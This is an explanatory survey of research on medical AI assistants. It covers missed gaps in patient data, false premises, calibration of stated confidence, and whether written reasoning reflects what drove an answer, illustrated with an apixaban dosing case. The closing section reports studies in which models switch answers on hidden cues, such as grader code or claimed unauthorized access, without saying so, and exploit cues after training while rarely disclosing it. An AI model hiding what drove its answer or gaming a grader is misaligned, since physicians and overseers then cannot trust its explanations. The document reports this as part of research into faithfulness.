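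### Systems that can list their assumptions

A rule-based program that keeps a record like MYCIN's can also mark which values are defaults and print them on request.

A Bayesian network represents each quantity as a variable and stores the probabilities that link them. If a value is missing, the network uses every possible value, weighted by its probability. Suppose the builders entered a 10% chance that a patient like ours has passed 1.5 mg/dL since her last test. The system would report a 90% chance that 5 mg is the right dose, and the physician could look up the 10%, dispute it and change it. Neither kind of system can list an assumption for which its builders made no rule or variable, such as the assumption that the laboratory didn't mix up two patients' samples.

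A language model has no checklist of required inputs. If a chart has no medication list, a plausible continuation is a recommendation for someone who takes no interacting drugs. The model may add "assuming no interacting medicines", but nothing in the process guarantees it. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* argues that models treat information missing from their input as if it carried no weight. Experiments would have to establish how often this happens.

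### Do models notice missing information?

A missing value matters only if it could change the conclusion. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tests this distinction using 16 clinical scores, which add up points for a patient's findings and compare the total with a threshold *T*. When some findings are missing, the total could lie anywhere between a minimum, *S*min, and a maximum, *S*max. The known findings determine the conclusion if *S*min ≥ *T* or *S*max < *T*. Otherwise, the correct response is that the conclusion can't be determined yet.

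The apixaban rule works the same way, with one point per criterion and a threshold of 2. If the creatinine were missing, our 82-year-old, 70 kg patient would have 1 or 2 points, so the dose would depend on the blood test. If she weighed 55 kg, she would already have 2 points, and the dose would be 2.5 mg whatever the test showed.

Watanabe and colleagues gave eight models written cases and tested each model only on the scores it could explain correctly. With complete information and a plain prompt, the models were right 93% to 100% of the time. When missing findings left the answer open, they recognised this in only 11% (GPT-5.2) to 64% (Llama 4 Maverick) of cases. A physician classified 125 errors that the models made when told to think step by step, and in 102 of them the model had filled in a plausible value for a missing finding.

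A sterner prompt, in which the user would go to prison for any mistake, raised the range to 43–86%. Some models just became more cautious in general. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, also began to withhold answers when the data did settle the question, and its accuracy on those cases fell from 81% to 62%. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 43% to 67% on the open cases without losing accuracy on the settled ones. Asking the models to review their own answers didn't help.

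Newer models do better when they write out their reasoning before answering, but a chart with more information can still mislead them. In *When to Stop Asking*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of incomplete cases and asked which case contained enough information to determine the answer. Without reasoning, the models were wrong on 34% to 43% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. At their highest reasoning settings, they were wrong on 2% to 20%, and GPT-5.5 did best.

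The researchers then added one relevant finding to the unsettled case that still left it unsettled. The error rate of Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning, rose from 12.5% to 23.3%. GPT-5.5's rose from 1.7% to 5.0%, but it made too few errors to rule out chance. The test used short synthetic cases and a forced choice, so it doesn't show how often a model would make the same mistake with a single real patient.

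### Do models ask for what is missing?

Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, let three models choose between giving a diagnosis, asking for one more piece of information, and passing the case to a clinician. They showed the models 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the records of 50 synthetic patients, without saying how much was hidden. In 137 of the 200 resulting situations, at least two models chose differently. With the full record, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis 92% of the time, while Qwen 3.8 27B still asked for more information in half the cases. Asking isn't necessarily a mistake, since a full record can leave a diagnosis uncertain, but a hospital's assistant would behave very differently if one model replaced the other.

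It is also unclear whether the models ask good questions. When Qwen asked for more information, Yang and Wu compared the item it chose with a random item from the hidden part of the record. Qwen then made a diagnosis in 68% of cases after its own choice and 57% after the random one, but statistical tests of the difference were inconclusive. Its choices also did not reliably lead to more correct diagnoses.

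The information real users leave out is rarely a set of neatly separate items. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and checked whether models still answered as if nothing were missing. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the rates of answering this way were 6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 14% for GPT-5.5 itself, 16% for Grok 4.3 and 28% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When models from the three other companies judged GPT-5.5, its rate rose to 30%.

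Two independent clinicians who reviewed a sample of 50 responses were stricter overall than the four AI judges. One clinician judged that 52% of the responses handled the gap properly and the other 70%, compared with 66% to 84% for the AI judges. These rates are rough because the deletion was crude. Of the 33 shortened messages behind the sample, 14 could still be answered and seven had nothing to do with a clinical decision.

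Models withhold answers more readily when the interface offers that option. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, found that an explicit choice to abstain improved safety more than a larger model or more elaborate prompting. But when Afrasyab removed the patient's description from 100 multiple-choice questions and added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question," the models still picked another answer in 10% to 20% of cases.

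Users may not notice these guesses, partly because many of them are right. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) reports that a Qwen model answered 58% of one set of medical exam questions correctly when given limited patient information and 86% when given all of it. A physician who checks a few answers against the outcome could easily conclude that the assistant had enough information.

### Do models reject false premises?

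Suppose the physician writes, "She's over 80, so she needs the reduced dose. Once or twice a day?" The assistant could reply "twice a day", which answers the question correctly but doesn't correct the physician's mistake. The label requires a second criterion besides age for the reduced dose, so the patient would get half the dose she should have.

*Cancer-Myth* (2025) describes this failure in answers to real questions from cancer patients. The answers were generally good, averaging 4.13 for GPT-4 Turbo and 3.20 for human social workers. But the physicians who assessed them observed that when a question rested on a false belief, the models often answered without correcting it. The researchers then wrote questions designed to provoke the error, so failure rates on those questions are weak evidence of how often ordinary questions would cause it.

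*MedRedFlag* (2026) uses real patient questions and scores each false assumption separately. An answer gets credit only if it clearly addresses or corrects the assumption, so sound advice that does neither scores zero. This standard is sensible for decision support because a user who keeps a false belief may act on it again with the next patient.

### Asking for a list, or changing an input

The simplest way to look for assumptions is to ask the model to list them. The list can be useful even if it doesn't match what the model actually assumed, because the physician can check each item against the chart. If the list includes "kidney function is stable", she will think to order a blood test. But it may contain a dozen harmless items and omit the one that matters. The *ClinDet-Bench* results give reason for caution, because models that could explain a score correctly still filled in its missing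 items without support.

The alternative is to change an input and run the assistant again, as in the test with the edited dam manual. For the apixaban case, the label shows what should happen:

| Input | Criteria met | Correct dose, twice daily |
|---|---|---|
| As supplied: age 82, 70 kg, creatinine 1.2 mg/dL | 1 (age) | 5 mg |
| Creatinine changed to 1.4 | 1 (age) | 5 mg |
| Creatinine changed to 1.7 | 2 (age, creatinine) | 2.5 mg |
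| Weight changed to 65 kg | 1 (age) | 5 mg |
| Weight changed to 58 kg | 2 (age, weight) | 2.5 mg |

If the assistant gives 5 mg at 1.2 and 2.5 mg at 1.7, the physician learns that its answer depends on the creatinine level, and so on her patient's kidney function having stayed about the same. A nurse can check the patient's weight within minutes, but only a new blood test will show whether the creatinine level is still accurate. If the assistant still gives 5 mg at 1.7, it has failed to apply the rule, and she should distrust its other doses too.

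Changing an input tests the assistant's behaviour without relying on its account of itself. The test shows whether the answer would change if an assumption were false, but not whether the assumption is true.

### Can a model say what would change its answer?

The physician could more easily ask the assistant what would have to be different for it to recommend 2.5 mg. The reply, which researchers call a self-generated counterfactual explanation, describes a changed input that would supposedly have led the assistant to a different answer.

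In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether such replies are true. They gave seven models three yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a person had heart disease from their age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, or whether a house cost more than $1.5 million. Each task had only two to four inputs, so the researchers could collect a model's answer to every combination and find exactly where its answer changed. They then asked the model to alter a case so that its answer would change, and gave it the altered case in a fresh conversation.

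An explanation is valid if the answer does flip, and minimal if no smaller change would have flipped it. To measure how far a valid explanation overshoots, the researchers used

excess distance = *d*(original, model's version) − *d*(original, nearest version that flips the answer)

where *d* is the average difference across the inputs, each expressed as a share of that input's range. Suppose creatinine were the only input and could run from 0.5 to 4.5 mg/dL. The nearest value that halves the dose is 1.5, at a distance of 0.3/4, or 0.075. If the assistant answered "3.5", the distance would be 2.3/4, or 0.575, and the excess would be 0.5.

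When asked only for a change, the models usually gave valid explanations, but the changes were much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 gave valid explanations every time, with an average excess of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When it had to raise a house's price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house the task allowed in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest possible change, the models often made changes too small to flip the outcome. On the income task, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, they found the nearest flipping point 15% of the time, and no model did so more than 32% of the time on any task.

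Either kind of error could mislead the physician. If the assistant tells her the dose would change at a creatinine of 3.5, that is true, but she may conclude that a rise to 1.7 would be harmless. If it tells her the dose would change at 1.3, she may worry about a change in creatinine that makes no difference.

Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. Arithmetic did not explain them, at least for o3, which picked the nearest of four options in all 1,000 trials of a separate test. Unstable answers were not the main cause either. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its failed explanations failed under every wording. In 30 reasoning texts from a DeepSeek model, they found no explicit attempt to predict its own answers, and the model often wrote about the decision boundary as if it belonged to another system. Telling it to predict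 itself raised validity only from 21% to 23%. They suggest the failures occur because training never rewards a model for predicting its own behaviour in a separate conversation.

The models are now old, and the tasks had no published rule to consult. An apixaban assistant, by contrast, could name the 1.5 threshold by quoting the label. The physician can check the quote, but that won't show her whether the assistant itself changes the dose at that threshold.

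Later work is more favourable to self-explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gave a second model the first model's explanation and asked it to predict the first model's answer to a related case. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also helped human readers, although the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers constructed the changed cases. These results are compatible with those of Mayne and colleagues, because an explanation can help a reader predict an answer without identifying the point at which the answer changes, and a dosing decision may depend on that point.

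### What changed inputs can miss

A real chart has too many combinations of inputs to test. Twenty yes-or-no items have more than a million, and even the tiny tasks in Mayne and colleagues' study required between 1,600 and 1,936 predictions each. In practice, a user changes a few inputs, one at a time.

Changing one input at a time can miss inputs that matter only together. A 75-year-old who weighs 70 kg and has a creatinine of 1.2 meets none of the apixaban criteria. Lowering the weight to 58 kg or raising the creatinine to 1.7 leaves the dose at 5 mg, but doing both halves it. A physician who made each change separately would wrongly conclude that neither input mattered.

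Random variation can also look like an effect. An assistant that ignores creatinine might recommend 5 mg in 90% of runs and 2.5 mg in the rest. If the physician ran it once at 1.2 and once at 1.7, she would have a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) of getting the same pair of doses that a sound assistant would give. With five runs at each value, the chance of getting the right dose every time falls below one in 100,000. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question, Llama's answers varied mostly in a narrow band around the point where they flipped, so 1.7 is a better test value than the threshold of 1.5.

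The hardest assumptions to catch are those that nobody thinks to vary. Suppose our physician works in Sydney and tests the assistant by raising the creatinine to 2.0. It recommends 2.5 mg, as the two-of-three rule requires, and appears to pass. But the Australian label rules out apixaban when creatinine clearance is below 25 mL a minute. By the Cockcroft–Gault formula, a standard estimate of kidney function, a woman of 82 who weighs 70 kg and has that creatinine clears about 24. The assistant has applied the American label, and no change to the patient's data would reveal this.

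## Does its stated confidence match how often it is right?

A physician who has no time to vary the inputs may look at the confidence figure instead. Suppose the screen shows "5 mg twice daily, 95% confident". The dose is either right or wrong for this patient, so this one case can't show whether the 95% was accurate. To check that, researchers have to collect many answers given at about 95% confidence and count how many were correct.

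### Measuring calibration and discrimination

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a system's answers into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the standard formula:

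ECE = Σ*m* (|*B*m| / *N*) × |acc(*B*m) − conf(*B*m)|

Here *N* is the number of answers, |*B*m| is the number in bin *m*, acc is the share of that bin's answers that were right, and conf is their average confidence.

Suppose a dosing assistant gives 200 answers. It puts 90% beside 100 of them, of which 72 are right, and 60% beside the other 100, of which 58 are right. Its error is

0.5 × |0.72 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.58 − 0.60| = 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10,

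or 10 percentage points. Nearly all of it comes from the answers at 90%, which a busy physician is the most likely to accept without checking.

Now suppose the assistant gave the same 200 answers but put 65% beside every one. Its calibration would be perfect, because 130 of the 200 were right. But the physician could not use the figure to decide which answers to check, because it would be the same for right and wrong ones.

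The constant figure lacks discrimination, meaning it doesn't give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The standard measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. It averages the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better.

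| Confidence shown for the same 200 answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60% | 10 points | 0.58 | 0.239 |
| 65% every time | 0 | 0.50 | 0.228 |
| 72% or 58% | 0 | 0.58 | 0.223 |

The third row shows the effect of correcting the original figures to match the results. The calibration error disappears, but discrimination stays poor because the same answers still share each of the two figures. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025), a review, distinguishes calibration from discrimination in people as well as machines, and calls the latter sensitivity.

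### Where the figure comes from

The easiest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model to write one, but that figure need not reflect how often the model has been right. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of nine models from 2024 or earlier on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The models usually wrote figures above 80, in multiples of five, whether or not they were right. The AUROC, which measures how well the figures separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance), ranged from 0.51 for Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini to 0.70 for GPT-4o. Written figures also depend on how the question is worded. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer presented as their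 own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

A second source is the probability that the model computes for each word fragment, or token, as it writes. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a question *x* is the product of its token probabilities:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × *p*(*y*T | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*T₋₁)

For a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose. In the same experiment, Bentegeac and colleagues found that, for every model, this probability separated right from wrong answers better than the confidence it stated in writing, with AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.87. When they split GPT-4o's answers at the probability that best separated right from wrong, 98% of those above it were right, compared with 66% of those below.

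These probabilities are harder to interpret when the answer is free text. "Give 5 mg twice a day" and "The dose is 5 mg, twice daily" mean the same thing but split the probability between them, so a low probability may only mean that the answer can be worded in many ways. If the model has just written an argument for 5 mg, the final "5" will also have a probability close to 100%, even if the argument is bad. Many users can't get these probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and Gemini models because the models' interfaces did not supply them.

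A third method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, first group the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. They then measure how widely the answers spread across the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ*c* *p*(*c*) log *p*(*c*)

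where *p*(*c*) is the share of probability in group *c*. Suppose the engineer at the dam asks ten times how much water the spillway can pass. If every answer means 2,000 cubic metres a second, the entropy is 0, even if the wording differs each time. If five answers say 2,000 and five say 1,400, it is 1, using logarithms to base 2.

High entropy is a good reason to check an answer, but low entropy doesn't rule out an error the model makes every time. The apixaban assistant could recommend 5 mg in all ten runs because each run receives the same three-month-old creatinine result. The method also multiplies the cost and waiting time by the number of runs.

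Developers can also train a separate program, called a calibrator, on past answers that someone has marked right or wrong. The simplest kind rescales the confidence figures, as in the third row of the table above. *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI* (Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate kind, which takes numbers from inside a small model as it writes and compares its behaviour with that of a larger model during training. It condenses the results into 15 indicators and uses them to predict whether the answer is correct. This needs only one run of the small model. But a calibrator learns the errors in its training examples, and these may change with the task or with the next version of the model. Ermilova and colleagues found that a calibrator trained in programming, mathematics or medicine could work in another of these fields, but not always the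 other way round.

Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), replaces the single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Suppose a hospital wants 90% coverage and has 99 past patients whose correct dose it knows. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each past patient, compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the assistant gave to the correct dose, so that a high score means a bad miss.
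2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Say it is 0.70.
3. For a new patient, list every dose whose score is at most 0.70, which means every dose with a probability of at least 0.30.

If the assistant gives our patient a probability of 0.62 for 5 mg, 0.35 for 2.5 mg and 0.03 for no apixaban, the list contains both 5 mg and 2.5 mg, so the physician knows she has to find out more before choosing.

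The guarantee holds because the new patient's score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the order, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the first 90. This is true even if the assistant's probabilities are poor, although poor probabilities produce lists too long to be useful. The new patient and the past patients must be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same population in no particular order. If the hospital starts to admit sicker patients, the guarantee no longer holds.

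Even when the 90% coverage holds, it is an average over all patients. Coverage could be 98% for four fifths of them and 58% for the rest and still average 90%, and the physician can't tell from the list which group her patient belongs to. Free text is also harder to handle, because someone must first decide which answers are candidates for the list.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared ways of estimating uncertainty on clinical questions and found none that worked consistently across specialties and question types.

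### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models produce confident falsehoods because both stages of their training favour it. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts in that text, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate on the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. For arbitrary facts, they expect the rate of false statements to be at least the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

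The second stage could teach a model to write "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare models discourage it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure, so developers who train for high scores will tend to produce models that guess.

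Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of the main tests instead of adding new hallucination tests. For example, if a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost three, a guess with probability *p* of being right would score *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 75%. A model could then raise its score by withholding guesses below that threshold.

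The argument explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but it doesn't fully explain why the model writes "98%" beside the answer. A test that marks only the answer would give a guess the same score whether it was labelled 98% or 30%. Developers may have little incentive to make the confidence figure accurate because few of them publish a score for it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They also cite evidence, including OpenAI's report on GPT-4, that training on human feedback made calibration worse even when it improved accuracy.

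### How well calibrated are recent models?

On medical exam questions, the best models of 2025 came within several points of good calibration. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 2,000 questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties, from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions. After each answer, they prompted the model again to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

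| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0 points |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.6% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-5 nano | 84.6% | 9.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7 points |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but one of the worst calibrated, because it was overconfident. Calibration varied more by medical specialty than between most of these models, with an average calibration error of 4.1 points for skin diseases and 14.1 for social and preventive medicine. Some of that spread is chance. If a perfectly calibrated model put 90% on every answer, its accuracy on 100 questions would still typically differ from 90% by two or three points.

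A system that is right more often than it claims can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 10 points and still make hardly any confident mistakes. It therefore doesn't follow that at least one decision in ten gets confidently wrong advice, which is how Boie and colleagues interpret that figure. In the invented example, the ECE was 10 points, and 28 of the 100 answers given with 90% confidence were wrong.

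Which model looks better can also depend on the measure. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a comparison of a Claude and a Gemini model on blistering diseases of the mouth, reports a better Brier score for Claude (0.047 against 0.056) and a better ECE for Gemini (8.3 points against 25.1). These results are compatible because a model that is often right and gives its wrong answers lower confidence can still report confidence levels that are systematically too low or too high. A hospital that plans to review every answer below a certain confidence should therefore ask for the accuracy above and below that threshold.

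Newer models can still be badly overconfident outside medicine. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had six models answer 41 questions, three times each, about a folder of invented financial and insurance documents. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of at least 90%. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but 83% of the answers were right. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, the model gave 118 answers a confidence of at least 90%, with an average of 98.4%, and 81% of those were right.

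Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did better. In the same band, its average confidence and accuracy were both about 95% when it had only the relevant documents. With the full folder, its confidence averaged 93.5% and its accuracy was 89%. But only about 65% of its answers at 80–89% confidence were right in either condition. These results come from few questions, and Sánchez, of the company Toryx, found that the automatic marking had rejected some correct answers because of their format, so the true gaps between confidence and accuracy are probably smaller. Across all six models, 72% of wrong answers with the full folder had a stated confidence of 80% or more, and a provisional re-marking lowered this to about 50%.

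The strongest general models can match a person on some tests. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, a quarter of them about things the models could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and one human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than random guessing. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was newer than several models that beat it.

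### Why good calibration may not carry over

Calibration depends on the mix of cases as well as the system. Suppose an assistant is right on 95% of routine cases and 45% of difficult ones, and states 85% confidence in every answer. At a hospital where 80% of cases are routine, it is right 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 45% = 85% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. At a specialist centre where half the cases are difficult, the same assistant is right 70% of the time, so its stated confidence is 15 points too high.

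A model's calibration can depend heavily on the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro shared the best score on ConfidenceBench, but *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) lists it among several models that were 99% to 100% confident in their answers to chemistry questions while getting only 56% to 72% of them right. Claude Opus 4.6 was well calibrated on the same questions, with average confidence and accuracy both at 83.8%. The paper promotes its own training method for calibration, so its choice of test may exaggerate the problem. Even so, a hospital could not have predicted the chemistry result from the ConfidenceBench score.

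Token probabilities can fail in the same way. When Bentegeac and colleagues repeated their test with exam questions from mainland China, the AUROC of the token probabilities fell from 0.71 to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, and from 0.73 to 0.59 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Both are small models, and the larger ones held up better.

Correcting a model's confidence on clean data doesn't solve the problem. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) blurred and distorted test images to increasing degrees. The image classifiers became worse calibrated as the distortion grew, including those whose confidence the researchers had corrected on undistorted images. Those models are old and did not generate text, but for any model, a correction learned from one set of errors may not fit another.

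*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models' confidence matched their accuracy on 500 MedMCQA questions. On the original questions, GPT-5 was right 83% of the time with an average confidence of 81%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 4 points. The researchers then replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time. Its average confidence fell to 69%, and its ECE rose to 60 points.

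The stated confidence did give some warning of wrong answers. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer with high confidence on 19% of the altered questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o, although GPT-4o chose the new option twice as often. The test is also a little unfair, because only the correct option was removed and the questions still contained enough information to work out the answer. Choosing the nearest remaining option counted as wrong, but that isn't quite the same as failing to notice a gap in a patient's chart.

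In another part of the study, Tahermazandarani and colleagues added warnings that clinical details might be missing but left the questions themselves unchanged. Accuracy and stated confidence both hardly changed. They count the steady confidence as a failure, but GPT-5 would have become less well calibrated if it had lowered its stated confidence.

Corrupted inputs are harder to handle, because the confidence figure is usually calculated as if they were correct. Suppose the apixaban assistant applies the dose rule correctly 98% of the time and displays 98%. It would be perfectly calibrated on a benchmark, where every creatinine value is correct by design. But if one chart in ten at the hospital contains an outdated value that leads to the wrong dose, the assistant is right only about 88% of the time (0.9 × 98%). It would still display 98%, because an outdated value of 1.2 looks the same as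 a current one.

### How people read confidence

Most users of a chat assistant see no token probabilities and judge its confidence from the wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with people's confidence in the same answers. People read the models' explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

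In UC Irvine's announcement of the study (2025), Steyvers describes two problems. People's confidence in the answers was too high compared with the models' own (the calibration gap), and people were worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones (the discrimination gap). Both gaps narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence. The models are now old, so the gaps may be a different size for current ones. But the result shows that an assistant's internal confidence can contain useful information about its errors that its wording doesn't convey.

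Small differences in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer introduced by various phrases:

| Phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

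"I would answer" expresses no particular confidence, but people relied on it as often as on "fairly sure". Their reliance on "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" differed by 32 points, although few speakers would intend such a large difference. The figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so some of that difference may be chance. US intelligence analysts avoid part of this problem because Directive 203 ties "likely" and "very likely" to fixed ranges. A language model's "fairly sure" has no agreed range, and two models may be right at quite different rates when they use it.

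Expressions of doubt can help people reject wrong answers. In an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), *"I'm Not Sure, But…"*, 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional search engine built on a language model. When its answers included first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but…", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. An exploratory analysis attributed the improvement to people accepting fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but…", had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The participants were not clinicians treating their own patients, and clinicians may read the same phrases differently.

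The benefit of expressing doubt depends on which recommendations carry it. If the vendor adds "I'm not sure, but…" to every recommendation, the physician who accepts 90% of correct recommendations and 60% of wrong ones might accept a third fewer of each, or 60% and 40%. Her overreliance falls, but her acceptance gap also shrinks, from 30 points to 20. To widen the gap, the assistant would have to express doubt more often when it is wrong than when it is right, which it can't do if it states 65% confidence every time.

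## Are the reasons it gives the reasons it answered as it did?

Suppose the apixaban patient's chart also contains a line from a former colleague saying "I'd give her 2.5 mg." The assistant now recommends 2.5 mg and explains that the patient is 82 and that older people bleed more easily. The statement about age is true, but the label requires a second criterion for the lower dose. If the assistant goes back to 5 mg when the line is deleted, the colleague's opinion changed the recommended dose, and the explanation left it out.

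Researchers use the same comparison to test whether a stated reason is faithful. They ask a model a question, ask it again with an added cue that points to a different answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to the answer the cue suggests. The cue made the difference in those cases, so a faithful explanation should mention it. The basic measure is

disclosure rate = switched answers whose explanation mentions the cue / all switched answers

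If a cue switches 40 of 100 dosing answers, and the explanations for 10 of those 40 mention the cue, the disclosure rate is 25%. Some answers would have switched on a second run even without the cue, so researchers have to correct for chance. The test doesn't require access to the model's internal computation, so outsiders can run it on commercial systems.

### The first experiments

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position, then asked a new question. The models often picked the option in that position. Across a suite of tasks, the planted biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, while the models justified their wrong answers on other grounds. *The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated*, a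 post otherwise sceptical of this literature, accepts that if the answer changes with a feature the chain of thought never mentions, the written reasoning can't be the only thing that determines the answer.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) kept the question the same and edited the model's reasoning. In one test, they cut the chain of thought short after each sentence and made the model answer from what was left. In another, they inserted a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the reasoning to reach it.

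The chain of thought changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Without writing any reasoning, the model got 82% to 96% of the science questions right, compared with 28% of the algebra problems, so it relied less on written reasoning for the science questions. This doesn't fully explain the differences between tasks, because on a set of logic questions reasoning often changed the answers but hardly improved accuracy.

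Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* re-examines that pattern in other model families and questions whether the measure captures faithfulness or only how well a model can answer without its reasoning.

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a similar test in medicine, a small study in which researchers deleted steps one at a time from models' reasoning about multiple-choice questions. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer, and they improved answers about as often as they harmed them. But deleting single steps can miss a fact that the model used, for example if the reasoning states it twice.

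### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model that its developer has trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. One might expect its reasoning to be more faithful, since the training rewards reasoning that leads to right answers. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using exam questions and six kinds of cue:

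| Cue | What the researchers added |
|---|---|
| Suggestion | A remark that the user, or a professor, thinks the answer is X |
| Earlier answer | A scripted turn in which the model has already answered X |
| Visual mark | A black square beside the right option in the examples, and beside X in the real question |
| Metadata | Tags around the question that list X as the answer |
| Marking code | A snippet of program code that accepts only X |
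| Unauthorised access | A message that the model has broken into a system and that the answer is X |

When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young (2026) points out in *Lie to Me* that the explanations that omitted the cue were longer than those that mentioned it, so a reader can't assume a longer explanation is more complete. In another part of the study, training made models exploit cues more often, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

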